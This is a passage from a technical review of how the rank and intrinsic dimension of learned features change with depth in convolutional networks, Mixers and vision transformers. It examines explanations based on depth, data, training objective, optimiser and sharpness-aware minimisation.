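| Raghu and colleagues | training data, choice of heads | attention distance, CKA | not measured |
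| Santiago Toledo and Martínez | training recipe | attention distance and entropy, accuracy | not measured |
| Tolstikhin and colleagues | pixel order, amount of data | accuracy, shape of learned filters | not measured |
| Nguyen and colleagues | patch size, pixel order | accuracy | not measured |
| Wu and colleagues | mixture of weights | accuracy | not measured |

Locality also may not push dimension in only one direction. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are highly correlated. If a filter covers nine grey pixels, each with variance 1, and every pair has a correlation of 0.9, the principal variances are one of 8.2 and eight of 0.1, which gives a participation ratio of 1.2. If the nine pixels come from scattered places and every pair has a correlation of only 0.1, the variances are one of 1.8 and eight of 0.9, and the ratio is 8.3. Shuffling the pixels therefore raises the dimension of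 each filter's input. In Kazemian and colleagues' experiment, the same kind of shuffle made brain prediction worse. If the higher dimension carried through to the last layer, locality would improve the features while lowering their dimension.

Locality can also have the opposite effect. On the ring of 14 positions, one layer of uniform global averaging gave every position the same value, while local averaging kept the broad differences between positions for many layers. If each position counts as a point in the cloud, local mixing preserves more variation than global averaging. Pooling over the whole image then discards that variation. The direction of the effect may therefore depend on the layer and on which vectors make up the cloud.

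Researchers could test this directly, with little compute, by passing the same photographs through one untrained convolutional network twice, once with the pixels in their usual order and once with a fixed shuffle. They could then compare the effective rank at every layer, both for single positions and for pooled vectors. The weights, width and nonlinearity would stay the same, so any difference would come from the match between local filters and the layout of natural images.

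## The view that depth compresses every architecture

The explanations so far attribute the shape of features to the mixing layer, but a fourth attributes it to depth, which all the families share. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so once a layer erases a difference between two images, no later layer can restore it. On this view, a ResNet, a Mixer and a vision transformer all compress their features from input to output, however they mix information across positions.

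### Why rank cannot grow

In *Rank Diminishing in Deep Neural Networks*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a theorem about Jacobians. A function's Jacobian is the matrix of its partial derivatives, which describe how each output entry responds to a small change in each input entry. Its rank is the number of independent directions in which small changes to the input can move the output. For example, the function that maps $(x, y, z)$ to $(x+y,\; x+y,\; z)$ has a Jacobian of rank 2, because raising $x$ and lowering $y$ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged.

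Write $f_k$ for layer $k$ and $F_k$ for the first $k$ layers together. By the chain rule, $J_{F_k} = J_{f_k} J_{F_{k-1}}$, and the rank of a product of matrices is never higher than the rank of either factor. If the rank of a network is the highest rank that its Jacobian reaches on any input, then

$$\mathrm{Rank}(F_1) \ge \mathrm{Rank}(F_2) \ge \dots \ge \mathrm{Rank}(F_L).$$

The true dimension of the surface on which the features lie obeys the same chain of inequalities. The proof requires only that the data lie on a smooth surface and that the layers are smooth almost everywhere, as ReLU layers are. It does not depend on how the layers mix positions, so the theorem covers all three families and cannot explain differences between them.

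Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not determine whether the rank must fall at all. A chain of rotations, for example, keeps full rank at any depth. They therefore add a condition under which the rank must fall. A layer removes at least one dimension for every independent direction in which its input can move without changing its output. Suppose a ReLU layer receives 768 numbers, of which 300 are negative. Small changes to those 300 have no effect, so the layer's Jacobian has rank 468 at that point. Pooling and coarsening the grid also discard directions.

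Skip connections counteract this loss of rank. The Jacobian of a block with a skip connection is $I + J_{\mathrm{Res}}$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J_{\mathrm{Res}}$ is the Jacobian of the layers that the connection bypasses. If $J_{\mathrm{Res}}$ shortens every vector, the sum cannot map any nonzero vector to zero, so the block keeps full rank. Feng and colleagues expect this at the start of training, when the bypassed layers usually contribute little. Even a large $J_{\mathrm{Res}}$ reduces the rank only if it maps some nonzero vector exactly to its negative. A small vision transformer with 197 tokens of 192 channels may therefore keep all 37,824 dimensions of its feature table through every block, and lose dimensions only when the classifier reads a single token.

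The theorem also applies only to the whole feature table, but many studies measure pooled vectors. For example, suppose images with two positions and one channel have features $(a, -a)$, where $a$ is positive and varies between images. The average is always 0, so the pooled cloud is a single point. After a ReLU, the features are $(a, 0)$ and the averages are $a/2$, which lie along a line. The pooled dimension has risen from 0 to 1, while the dimension of the full table has stayed at 1.

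The theorem also does not limit how many directions the features spread over. A layer can bend a straight segment into a winding curve, which raises the participation ratio but leaves the intrinsic dimension at 1. The claim that depth cannot add dimensions is therefore much weaker than the claim that depth concentrates features in fewer directions.

### What happens when random layers multiply

To estimate how fast the rank should fall in a very deep network, Feng and colleagues modelled the Jacobian of each layer as an independent random matrix with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. They tracked the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_n$ of the product, the factors by which the whole chain stretches its principal input directions. A product of square Gaussian matrices almost surely has full rank in the exact sense. What falls is its numerical rank, the number of singular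 values above a chosen fraction of the largest. For Gaussian matrices they obtained

$$\lim_{L \to \infty} \left(\frac{\sigma_k}{\sigma_1}\right)^{1/L} = \exp\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\psi\left(\tfrac{n-k+1}{2}\right) - \psi\left(\tfrac{n}{2}\right)\right]\right),$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large arguments. The right-hand side is then about $\sqrt{(n-k+1)/n}$.

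With $n = 768$, the middle singular value shrinks by about 29 per cent relative to the largest with every layer, so after 12 layers their ratio is less than 2 per cent of its starting value. The second-largest singular value shrinks by only about 0.07 per cent per layer and would need some 7,000 layers to fall to 1 per cent of the largest. Feng and colleagues emphasise that the numerical rank eventually drops to 1. That limit matters little for networks of ordinary depth, but the early loss of most of the weaker directions does matter.

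The effective rank gives a more practical summary. Applied to squared singular values instead of variances, it is about

$$n \exp\left(-\left[\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{L+1}\right]\right)$$

for a product of $L$ large Gaussian matrices. For $n = 768$ and 12 layers this is 87. Random composition alone can therefore compress a great deal, provided that nothing like a skip connection holds the directions together.

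Feng and colleagues also state a more general theorem, in which the Jacobians may follow nearly any distribution and some singular values still vanish relative to the largest. As worded, the theorem is too broad, because random rotations satisfy its assumptions, yet a chain of them keeps all singular values equal. It needs an added condition that makes the layers stretch different directions unequally.

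Experiments by Feng and colleagues suggest that real layers usually meet such a condition. In a linear network of 50 layers with 1,000 units each, the Jacobian rank and the dimension of the features both fell exponentially with depth under three kinds of random initial weights. The researchers also examined a 10,000-layer convolutional network with orthogonal initial weights, which keep each layer close to a rotation. The rank still tended to fall between layers 4 and 1,004, though somewhat more slowly.

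### Jacobian ranks in trained networks

Computing the full Jacobian of ResNet-50 for a single image takes more than 150 gigabytes of memory and several days. Feng and colleagues therefore kept only the columns for the central patch of 16 by 16 pixels. The patch has 768 colour values, so the rank of these columns, called the partial rank, cannot exceed 768. They proved that when the partial rank drops from one layer to the next, the full rank drops by at least as much.

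Partial rank fell with depth in all six ImageNet-trained networks tested: the convolutional networks ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, the Mixer-type networks GluMixer-24 and ResMLP-S24, and the transformers ViT-T and Swin-T. Keeping 95 per cent of each network's accuracy also took far fewer principal components of the final features than the layer has channels. This is the best evidence for the view, because the same procedure was used on all three families.

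The theorem does not guarantee the steady decline seen in all six trained networks, however, because the paper measures numerical rank, which can rise with depth. The paper's pseudocode applies the threshold to squared singular values, so it counts the singular values above roughly 1 per cent of the largest. Suppose one layer multiplies two directions by 1 and 0.001, and the next multiplies them by 0.001 and 1. The first layer alone has numerical rank 1. Together the layers multiply both directions by 0.001, so the numerical rank rises to 2.

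Training reduced the partial rank at layer 16 of ResNet-50 from 530 with random weights to 119. It also increased the length of the bypassed layers' output from 0.51 to 0.96 times that of their input. Feng and colleagues suggest that the skip connection protects rank less as this output grows. Since $I + J_{\mathrm{Res}}$ hardly ever loses exact rank, the trained layers more likely stretch directions very unevenly than erase them.

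Part of the decline comes from the architecture. Feng and colleagues removed the coarsening steps from two untrained ResNets, so that every layer of the larger one kept 802,816 entries. The partial rank still fell with depth, but the coarsening and pooling in the ordinary networks added a considerable drop near the end.

### Which directions disappear

A patch of 768 colour values can change in 768 independent directions. Nearly all of these changes look like noise, and few turn one natural photograph into another. A network could lose most of these directions without losing anything that distinguishes real images, so it is useful to track noise-like changes separately from changes between natural photographs.

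*Internal Representations of Vision Models Through the Lens of Frames* (Kvinge, Jorgenson and colleagues, 2022) uses neural frames to study how a network transforms small changes to an image. It takes one image and up to 19 such changes, for example a slight rotation, blur or shift in brightness. Each change gives a direction $v_j$, and the network's layers up to a given layer map it to $J v_j$, where $J$ is their Jacobian at the image. Together, the vectors $J v_j$ form the neural frame at that layer. If they all point the same way, the changes differ there only in size.

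To measure how spread out these vectors are, they use the stable rank,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix with columns $J v_j$. It runs from 1, when a single direction dominates, to the number of vectors. Squared singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give 1.25. Stable rank can rise when matrices are multiplied, as numerical rank can, and Kvinge and colleagues proved a bound on how far.

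In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, frames of random noise began with the highest stable rank and lost it quickly, while frames of natural changes kept theirs until the final classification layer. When Kvinge and colleagues randomly rotated a natural frame, which preserves all its lengths and angles, the network collapsed it as it did noise. The network's response therefore depends on the directions in which the frame's vectors point and can't be explained by their lengths and the angles between them.

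For natural changes, four convolutional networks and two transformers, ViT and Swin, all showed a plateau over most layers followed by a sharp drop in the last ones. The transformers' curves fluctuated more from layer to layer. Kvinge and colleagues think skip connections may partly explain the plateau, but Inception V3, one of the four convolutional networks, has a plateau without skip connections.

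These results fit the theorem but change its interpretation. The Jacobian's rank may shrink largely because the network loses sensitivity to noise, while the directions that matter for photographs survive to its last layers. Training a ResNet-18 from scratch strengthened those directions, raising the stable rank of natural changes in the last feature layer from about 1.5 to 3.5, while the stable rank of noise fell.

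### Profiles that rise before they fall

Measurements on whole clouds of images don't show a steady decline either. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) estimated the intrinsic dimension of features in AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models trained on ImageNet. The dimension rose in the early layers, then fell to its lowest value, between 13 and 24, at the output. Networks with a lower final dimension tended to be more accurate.

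Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, repeated the measurement on a ResNet-152 with 90,000 images. The estimator, Gride, works like TwoNN but compares more distant neighbours, which makes it less sensitive to noise. Before training, the intrinsic dimension fell from 45 after the first convolution to 18 at the output. The early peak appeared within the first 8 to 13 of the 90 epochs. The remaining epochs mainly lowered the dimension of the later layers, and the output ended at about 20. In this network, stacking untrained layers is enough to produce a low final dimension, and training adds the rise before it.

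The rise need not contradict the theorem, which rules out any increase in the true dimension, because estimates of dimension depend on scale. If 1,000 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 0.1 wide, neighbours are typically about one unit apart, far more than the strip's width, so the estimate is close to 1. If a layer then shrinks the length to 0.1, the strip becomes a square and the estimate rises to 2, although the surface had two dimensions all along. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) offers this explanation for increases near the input. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) reports the same rise and fall with three estimators, though the estimates may be too high at the early peak.

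Image transformers can have a different profile. *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* measures intrinsic dimension across the layers of Image GPT, OpenAI's transformer trained to predict the next pixel. The intrinsic dimension peaked early, at about 25, 28 and 32 in the small, medium and large versions, then fell to a minimum of about 22 at 30 to 40 per cent of the depth. In the two larger versions it rose again to a second, lower peak. At the output it was close to its value at the input.

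The task probably explains why the dimension rises again. A classifier can discard everything about a photograph except its category, but a network that predicts pixels needs the details again at the end. The features from the middle layers, where the dimension was lowest, were the most useful for recognising objects. The measurements also use vectors averaged over positions, so the second rise would not contradict the theorem even if the estimates were exact.

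Before training, Image GPT's profile was flat, while ResNet-152's fell. The mixing layer is only one difference that might explain this. Doimo measured the ResNet's entire feature maps, and the ResNet, unlike Image GPT, coarsens its grid.

### Late layers and the number of classes

In classifiers, the features at the end of the profile tend towards a particular geometry. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied networks that continue to train after they classify every training image correctly. They found that the features of each class shrink towards their average until the variation within the class is negligible, and named this neural collapse. The class averages also spread as far apart as possible. Measured from their common centre, they have equal lengths and equal angles to one another, an arrangement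 called a simplex equiangular tight frame. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) adds that the classifier's weights line up with these averages.

With $K$ classes of equal size, the collapsed cloud has equal variance in $K - 1$ directions and no variance in any other direction. For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, any two class averages have a cosine of $-1/9$, and the participation ratio is 9, however wide the layer is. The cloud is strongly anisotropic in the full space, but its variance is spread evenly over nine dimensions, which is very different from drift or a single dominant direction. ImageNet's thousand classes would need 999 dimensions, so a ResNet-18 with 512 final channels cannot reach the full pattern.

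Neural collapse describes the features of training images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) finds that a ResNet-18's features collapse on CIFAR-10's training images but not on its test images, and reports settings in which stronger collapse goes with worse test performance. The dimension a study measures for late features therefore depends partly on whether it uses training images.

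Harley, Stinis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis*, looked for signs of the same pattern before the last layer. They projected the features of each of the eight blocks of a ResNet-18 onto a few principal components and trained three simple classifiers on the projections. In blocks 6 to 8, two or three components gave 90 per cent of the best accuracy but held only 20 to 40 per cent of the variance. They conclude that the network collapses at block 5. The variance figures fit an even spread over nine directions, where two components would hold 22 per cent and three would hold 33, so the accuracy result doesn't show that the features have only two or three dimensions.

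Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, argue that the later layers of a large network often do little except compress features. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the features of each layer. The early layers, which they call the extractor, build linearly separable features. The later layers, which they call the tunnel, begin at the layer whose probe reaches 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the tunnel began at layer 4 of a 13-layer MLP, layer 7 of VGG-19 and layer 20 of ResNet-34.

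In the MLP and VGG-19, the numerical rank of the features fell inside the tunnel to about the number of classes. In the ResNet, it stayed higher and rose sharply at layer 29 before falling. Making the MLP deeper lengthened the tunnel but left the extractor unchanged, so the extra layers compressed the features. The tunnel was shorter when the task had more classes, which fits a final rank near the class count. Features from the tunnel were also worse for recognising categories outside the training set.

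The effect may be weaker in the networks most people use. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) points out that the original study included no vision transformers and used only 32 by 32 pixel images. In the 2024 paper's example, the tunnel in a version of VGG ran from layer 9 to 16 at that size, but only from layer 13 to 16 when the network was trained on 224 by 224 pixel images.

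### Composition or training?

If composition causes compression, an untrained network should already compress about as strongly as a trained one. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) tested this on language models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. Using public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B from before and after training, they multiplied the Jacobians of all 32 blocks to see how a small change at the input affects the output. The effective rank of the product, calculated from squared singular values, was about 326 with random weights and about 42 after training. It was 6.7 for Llama 3.1 8B and 5.9 for Gemma 4 E4B, both trained models.

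Fernando and Guitchounts describe OLMo's fall in effective rank as two orders of magnitude, but 326 to 42 is a factor of about eight. A factor of a hundred fits only a comparison with the last block of the untrained model, which has an effective rank of about 4,006 on its own. The untrained figure of 326 is probably too low, because they kept only the 512 largest singular values when they multiplied the matrices, so the product's effective rank could not exceed 512. The true effect of training is therefore probably larger than eightfold, and the fall from 4,006 to 326 may not mean that composition causes much of the compression before training begins.

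For 32 Gaussian layers of width 4,096, the random-matrix formula above predicts an effective rank of about 187. The trained models have effective ranks well below this. The untrained model's is higher, presumably because its skip connections keep each block close to the identity.

Fernando and Guitchounts also altered the trained Jacobians. They split each into a part that carries its eigenvalues and a remainder, which feeds some directions into others without affecting the eigenvalues. Removing the remainder raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45.4. Replacing it with random numbers of the same overall magnitude raised the rank to 216. The compression therefore depends on the particular structure that training builds into the layers.

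These results are consistent with the theorem of Feng and colleagues, by which exact rank cannot rise with depth. In Llama, the largest singular value of a typical block is between a hundred and several million times the smallest, so the smallest is not zero and each block is invertible. The product of the blocks is therefore also invertible and has exact rank 4,096 at every depth, although its effective rank is about 7. The theorem allows exact rank to stay constant while every softer measure falls sharply.

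The evidence does weaken the stronger claim that composition explains the compression in trained networks. Comparisons of image networks before and after training point in more than one direction:

| Network | Measure | Before training | After training | Found by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, layer 16 | partial Jacobian rank, at most 768 | 530 | 119 | Feng and colleagues |
| VGG-19, deep layers | numerical rank of features | higher, with a collapse in the first 75 steps | about 10 | Masarczyk and colleagues |
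| ResNet-152 | intrinsic dimension by layer | falls from 45 to 18 | rises, then falls to about 20 | Doimo |
| Image GPT | intrinsic dimension by layer | flat | early peak, then a minimum | *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* |
| ResNet-18, last feature layer | stable rank of natural changes | about 1.5 | about 3.5 | Kvinge and colleagues |

VGG-19 provides the clearest evidence against composition as the cause. It has no skip connections to preserve its rank, yet its rank collapsed to the number of classes only in the first steps of training. The best evidence for composition comes from ResNet-152, whose feature dimension fell by more than half with random weights. The language-model study is a limited guide to vision because it computed each Jacobian for a single token, so attention had no other positions to mix. It also measured sensitivity to small changes,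 which can be low even when the features of different inputs are widely spread. None of these before-and-after comparisons includes a Mixer.

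## The view that data and training set the dimension

Comparisons of networks before and after training show that training can narrow or widen their features. The fifth explanation builds on this and holds that the data and training method determine how many directions the features fill, while the architecture sets only an upper limit. Researchers can test this by keeping the architecture fixed and changing the data, the training objective or the optimiser, which is the rule that turns errors into weight changes. If the shape of the features then varies as much as it does between a ResNet and a vision transformer, comparing published models from the two families reveals little about their mixing layers.

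### One transformer on three datasets

Awadhiya (2025), in *The Inductive Bottleneck*, used DINO to train a vision transformer, ViT-Small with 12 layers and 384 channels, separately on three image datasets. DINO uses no labels; one copy of the network learns to match the output of a second, slowly changing copy that sees a different crop of the same image. After 100 epochs, Awadhiya computed the effective rank of the token vectors at every layer and divided it by 384.

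The lowest value, reached in layers 2 to 4, was about 23 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 30.5 per cent on Tiny ImageNet, another set of small object photographs. On UC Merced, a set of satellite images, it was about 95 per cent. On Tiny ImageNet the value fell from 58.1 per cent in the first layer to that low, then rose to 92.5 per cent in the last, so the features narrowed and then spread out. Awadhiya's explanation is that a network has to discard texture to recognise objects, whereas in satellite images texture is the signal.

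The result shows that the design of a transformer doesn't fix the dimension of its features, since the same 12 layers used anywhere from about 88 to 365 effective directions at their narrowest. It is much less clear that image content is responsible for the difference. Ranking the datasets by image size (32, 64 and 256 pixels across) gives the same order as ranking them by how much they depend on objects. Awadhiya also used patches of 4 by 4 pixels for the two object datasets and 16 by 16 for the satellite images. A 4 by 4 colour patch holds 48 numbers, so its linear embedding can bring at most 48 directions of image content, or 12.5 per cent of the width, into the first layer. A 16 by 16 patch holds 768 numbers, enough to fill the whole space.

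UC Merced also has only 2,100 images, compared with 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100. Both networks trained for 100 epochs, so the satellite network saw about 24 times fewer images, which may partly explain its flat profile.

Drift could also explain some of the dip, because Awadhiya's covariance formula does not subtract the mean. If the drift were as long as the typical deviation, even a perfectly even cloud would score only about 10 per cent. Awadhiya acknowledges that the study tested only one model size and did not force the rank down to see what happens. Training on all three datasets at one image size and one patch size, for the same number of steps, would be a fairer test of the explanation.

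### Natural and medical images

Konz and Mazurowski (2024), in *Pre-processing and Compression*, varied the data more systematically. They trained six convolutional networks, three VGGs and three ResNets, on two-class tasks from four natural and seven medical image datasets, with every image resized to 224 pixels wide. They estimated the intrinsic dimension at each layer from the distances between each image and its 20 nearest neighbours.

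In most cases the dimension rose and then fell, as in earlier work on ImageNet. The peak, averaged over the six networks, ranged from 6 on prostate MRI scans to 39 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Its standard deviation across the networks was between 1 and 9, so the choice of dataset generally mattered more than the choice of convolutional network. The peak was roughly twice the intrinsic dimension of the raw images, and the two had a correlation of 0.89 across the eleven datasets. This is the strongest evidence that the data determine the dimension, though it covers only convolutional networks.

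The same study found that the peak came later for natural images, at 57 per cent of the depth on average, than for medical ones, at 35 per cent. Konz and Mazurowski suggest that diagnosis relies on less abstract features, which a network can extract in earlier layers. But ImageNet peaked at 40 per cent, the same depth as brain MRI, chest X-rays and X-rays of bones and joints. The natural average is higher because of CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN, which peaked at 65 and 77 per cent. Their images are 32 pixels wide, and the researchers enlarged them sevenfold. Enlarged images are blurry, and a small filter needs more layers to cover the same part of the scene. The difference in depth may therefore come from resolution and have little to do with whether the images are medical.

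The estimates also depend on the number of training images. The average peak for natural datasets was 22 with 500 images and 29 with 1,750.

### Collapse without a mixing layer

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, removed the layer that mixes information between positions. Their network has six residual blocks, each containing only a channel-mixing MLP. Its input is sequences of 64 symbols from an alphabet of 16, generated by a Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. During training, they replaced 15 per cent of the symbols with a vector of zeros, and the network had to predict the missing symbols.

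They used two chains, one in which a symbol's influence faded after about one step and another in which it faded after about seven. With the short-range chain, the trained network's effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7 at the last layer, whereas before training it had barely changed with depth. With the long-range chain, it stayed between about 8 and 11 at every layer. When they averaged each sequence into one vector, the long-range data seemed to collapse too. They traced this to the chain staying among a few symbols for many steps, which makes the averages form a few clusters.

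Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards whatever does not help prediction and keeps the rest, but their set-up rules this out. A hidden position receives only zeros and has no access to its neighbours, so the network can at best learn how often each symbol occurs, as they acknowledge. The loss covers only hidden positions, so the order of the symbols never affects the weights, and the range of the correlations cannot have produced the difference. The two chains can affect the weights differently only through their symbol frequencies, which are nearly equal in the short-range chain and uneven in the long-range one.

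The measured vectors belong to visible symbols, which never enter the loss. The rank formula also doesn't subtract the mean, so a rank of 1.7 may reflect a drift in the mean as well as lost variation. The experiment still shows that features can crowd together without any exchange between positions, and that this can happen in the same network on one training set and not on another, but it doesn't explain why.

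### The training objective

The training objective can change the shape of the features even when the images stay the same. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Diffusibility of High-Dimensional Latents*, compared several versions of ViT-Base, which has 768 channels. They took 200,000 patch vectors from ImageNet images, scaled each to the same length, subtracted the mean and counted the principal components needed to account for a given share of the variance. DINO learns by matching views of one image, SigLIP2 by matching images with captions, and MAE, a masked autoencoder, by reconstructing the pixels of hidden patches.

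| Network | Training images | Components for 90% of variance | Components for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | ImageNet | 502 | 701 |
| DINOv2 | LVD-142M | 507 | 726 |
| SigLIP2 | WebLI | 460 | 715 |
| MAE | ImageNet | 103 | 578 |
| MAE | Instagram-3B | 197 | 595 |

DINO and MAE have the same width and were trained on the same images, yet DINO needs almost five times as many components to reach 90 per cent. Going from ImageNet to the far larger Instagram collection raised MAE's count only to 197, so the objective had a much larger effect than the data. Feng, Xu and colleagues suggest that a network that must reproduce pixels takes on the low dimension of photographs. This explanation is consistent with the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels, but they did not test it separately. When they trained DINOv2-L further to reconstruct images, the dimension of its features also fell.

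The gap between DINO and MAE depends on the threshold. At 99 per cent, the threshold used to compute feature rank, DINO needs only 1.2 times as many components as MAE, because MAE has a few strong directions and a long tail of weak ones.

The training objective also affects how dimension changes with depth. *Masked and Predictive Self-Supervised Pretraining for Brain MRI* (2026) compares networks trained to predict the features of missing parts of a scan. With the plain objective, JEPA, effective rank peaked earlier and then fell, while a variant called VCR-JEPA kept it high through most of the network. The pattern was similar in two groups of patients.

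### The optimiser

The optimiser changes the result even when the architecture, data and objective are fixed. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained ViT-Small on ImageNet for 300 epochs with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), Adam and Muon, tuning the learning rate separately for each. SGD follows the gradient directly. Adam rescales the step for each weight by the size of its recent gradients. Muon sets all the nonzero singular values of a weight matrix's gradient to 1, so every direction in the matrix gets a step of the same size.

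The effective rank, averaged over the 12 layers, was 1.9 with Adam, 3.4 with SGD and 6.9 with Muon. Ruan and colleagues also proved, for a one-layer classifier with a simple class structure, that Muon reaches any given training loss with a higher effective rank than Adam or plain gradient descent. When a few directions dominate the gradient, those directions grow fastest, and Muon removes this imbalance.

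These ranks are far below the 88 to 365 that Awadhiya found in a transformer of the same size. Ruan and colleagues compute them from one raw feature vector per image, without subtracting the mean. If drift accounts for 90 per cent of the total squared length and the rest spreads evenly over 100 directions, their formula gives a rank of 2.2. The optimisers may therefore differ mainly in how much drift they produce.

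A higher rank does not reliably mean better features either. In the same experiments, SGD gave the transformer nearly twice Adam's effective rank, but Adam's features transferred better to new tasks. *Manekko* (2026), a study of networks for three-dimensional medical scans, reports that an untrained network's effective rank on brain MRI matched that of one trained with SimCLR, a common method for training without labels. It concludes that feature diversity cannot explain performance.

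### Sharpness-aware minimisation

The optimiser study that bears most directly on the architecture families is Andriushchenko, Bahri and colleagues (2023), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Leads to Low-Rank Features*, because it includes a Mixer. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. At each step it moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss most, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. For small $\rho$ this amounts to minimising

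$$\ell(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert \nabla \ell(\theta) \rVert,$$

the loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient.

Andriushchenko and colleagues took public ImageNet models trained with and without SAM and computed their feature rank on 12,800 images. The three base-size models below all have 768 channels.

| Depth | Training | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 | Mixer-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After half the blocks | standard | 412 | 390 | 425 |
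| | SAM | 346 | 362 | 369 |
| After three quarters | standard | 467 | 484 | 301 |
| | SAM | 426 | 440 | 477 |
| Last block | standard | 680 | 672 | 695 |
| | SAM | 617 | 654 | 620 |

In the last block, the ranks of ViT-B/16 and the Mixer are within 15 components of each other under standard training, and SAM lowers them by 63 and 75. The optimiser therefore matters more there than the choice between attention and a token-mixing MLP. After three quarters of the blocks, standard training leaves the transformer with 166 more components than the Mixer, but SAM leaves the Mixer with 51 more. Which model compresses more at that depth therefore depends on the optimiser.

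SAM increased the rank only in the Mixer, from 301 to 477. In two larger vision transformers at the same depth, the rank fell from 595 to 314 and to 442. Andriushchenko and colleagues note the exception without explaining it. It comes from a single pair of trained models, so it may be a peculiarity of one of them.

The comparison between families has other weaknesses. The researchers used the class token for the transformers but the average over positions for the Mixer, so they compared different kinds of features. The public models also come from several papers, so their training recipes may differ in more than the use of SAM.

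Their experiments with ResNet-18 control for this, because they trained every network themselves and changed only $\rho$. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, the feature rank at the third of four stages fell steadily as $\rho$ grew. They avoided the last stage, where neural collapse pulls the rank towards the number of classes. Test error improved at first and then worsened, so the lowest rank did not give the best network. Results with ASAM, a variant of SAM, show the pattern on CIFAR-10:

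| $\rho$ | Feature rank | Test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,048 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 4,699 | 6.4 |
| 4 | 4,383 | 10.6 |

Low rank did not help by itself either. When the researchers forced the final features of a model trained to match images with captions through a narrow linear layer, the error changed from 23.3 to 22.7 per cent for image retrieval and from 22.2 to 22.9 per cent for text retrieval. SAM reduced these errors by 4.7 and 3.0 points.

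### How SAM lowers the rank

Andriushchenko and colleagues worked out a mechanism for a network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = a \cdot \sigma(Wx)$, where $\sigma$ is the ReLU and $w_j$ is the weight vector of hidden unit $j$. The length of the gradient depends on the activations themselves, so the penalty pushes active units down. At each step with learning rate $\eta$, SAM lowers the input to unit $j$ by

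$$\eta\rho\,\frac{\sqrt{\ell}}{\lVert \nabla f \rVert}\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x)\,\lVert x \rVert^2$$

on top of the change that fits the data. The push is proportional to the activation, so on the current image it fades as the unit approaches zero. The same change to the weights can still carry the unit below zero on similar images. A unit that is below zero on every image outputs a constant zero and adds no direction to the features.

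In a test with 100 hidden units and 20 training points, the feature rank fell from 19 to 4 under SAM, and at the largest $\rho$ only 10 units were ever active. The norm of the weights grew, so SAM does not work the way weight decay does.

This account holds only partly for deeper networks. In a ResNet-18 whose blocks end with a ReLU, 77 per cent of the units in the last stage stayed active at the largest $\rho$, compared with all of them under standard training. In a vision transformer, the number of active units did not fall. Almost every attention layer raised the feature rank of the class token, but by less when $\rho$ was larger. The class token starts out identical for every image, so it can acquire differences between images only through attention. SAM thus affects the transformer's geometry largely through the attention layers, which makes it hard to treat training and architecture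 as separate causes.

### Dimension during a single training run

Kapil and Upla (2026), in *TGO-I*, followed one ViT-Small/16 through 100 epochs of training on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet. After each epoch they passed the same 1,000 validation images through the network and computed the mean-centered covariance of the 197,000 token vectors at each layer. The effective rank rose in nearly all layers, while the share of variance in the first principal component fell. The embeddings before the first block hardly changed. The final class token ended with the highest effective rank and the smallest first component. The class token supplies only one vector per image, and small samples tend to understate dimension, so sample size can't explain its high rank.

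The rank was also generally higher in deeper layers, without the dip that Awadhiya found in a network of the same size. The two studies' runs differ in objective, data and patch size, any of which could explain the difference. Kapil and Upla changed nothing between runs, so they only observed how one network develops. They suggest that tokens may become more distinct, the network may find more meaningful directions, or its channels may become less redundant, but they don't choose among these explanations.

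### Agreement between many models

Konz and Mazurowski, Ruan and colleagues, and the ResNet experiments with SAM all vary training while keeping the architecture fixed. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, mostly compare networks that are already trained. They showed 22,248 photographs of objects to 162 models, including 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers and 9 Mixers. For each model, they used the second-to-last layer to compute a table of similarities between all pairs of images. They then broke each table down into 50 dimensions, each a list of how strongly every image shows some property, such as being an animal. They call a dimension universal if the other models have close matches for it.

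Many dimensions recurred across models, and the most universal ones mostly grouped images by meaning. Untrained networks scored near the bottom of the universality scale, so the agreement comes from training. Among 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet, architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality. This is weak evidence of no effect, because only six of the networks were Mixers and, based on the confidence interval, architecture could explain up to 29 per cent of the variation. The p-value was 0.33 after correction for multiple tests and would have been about 0.07 without it.

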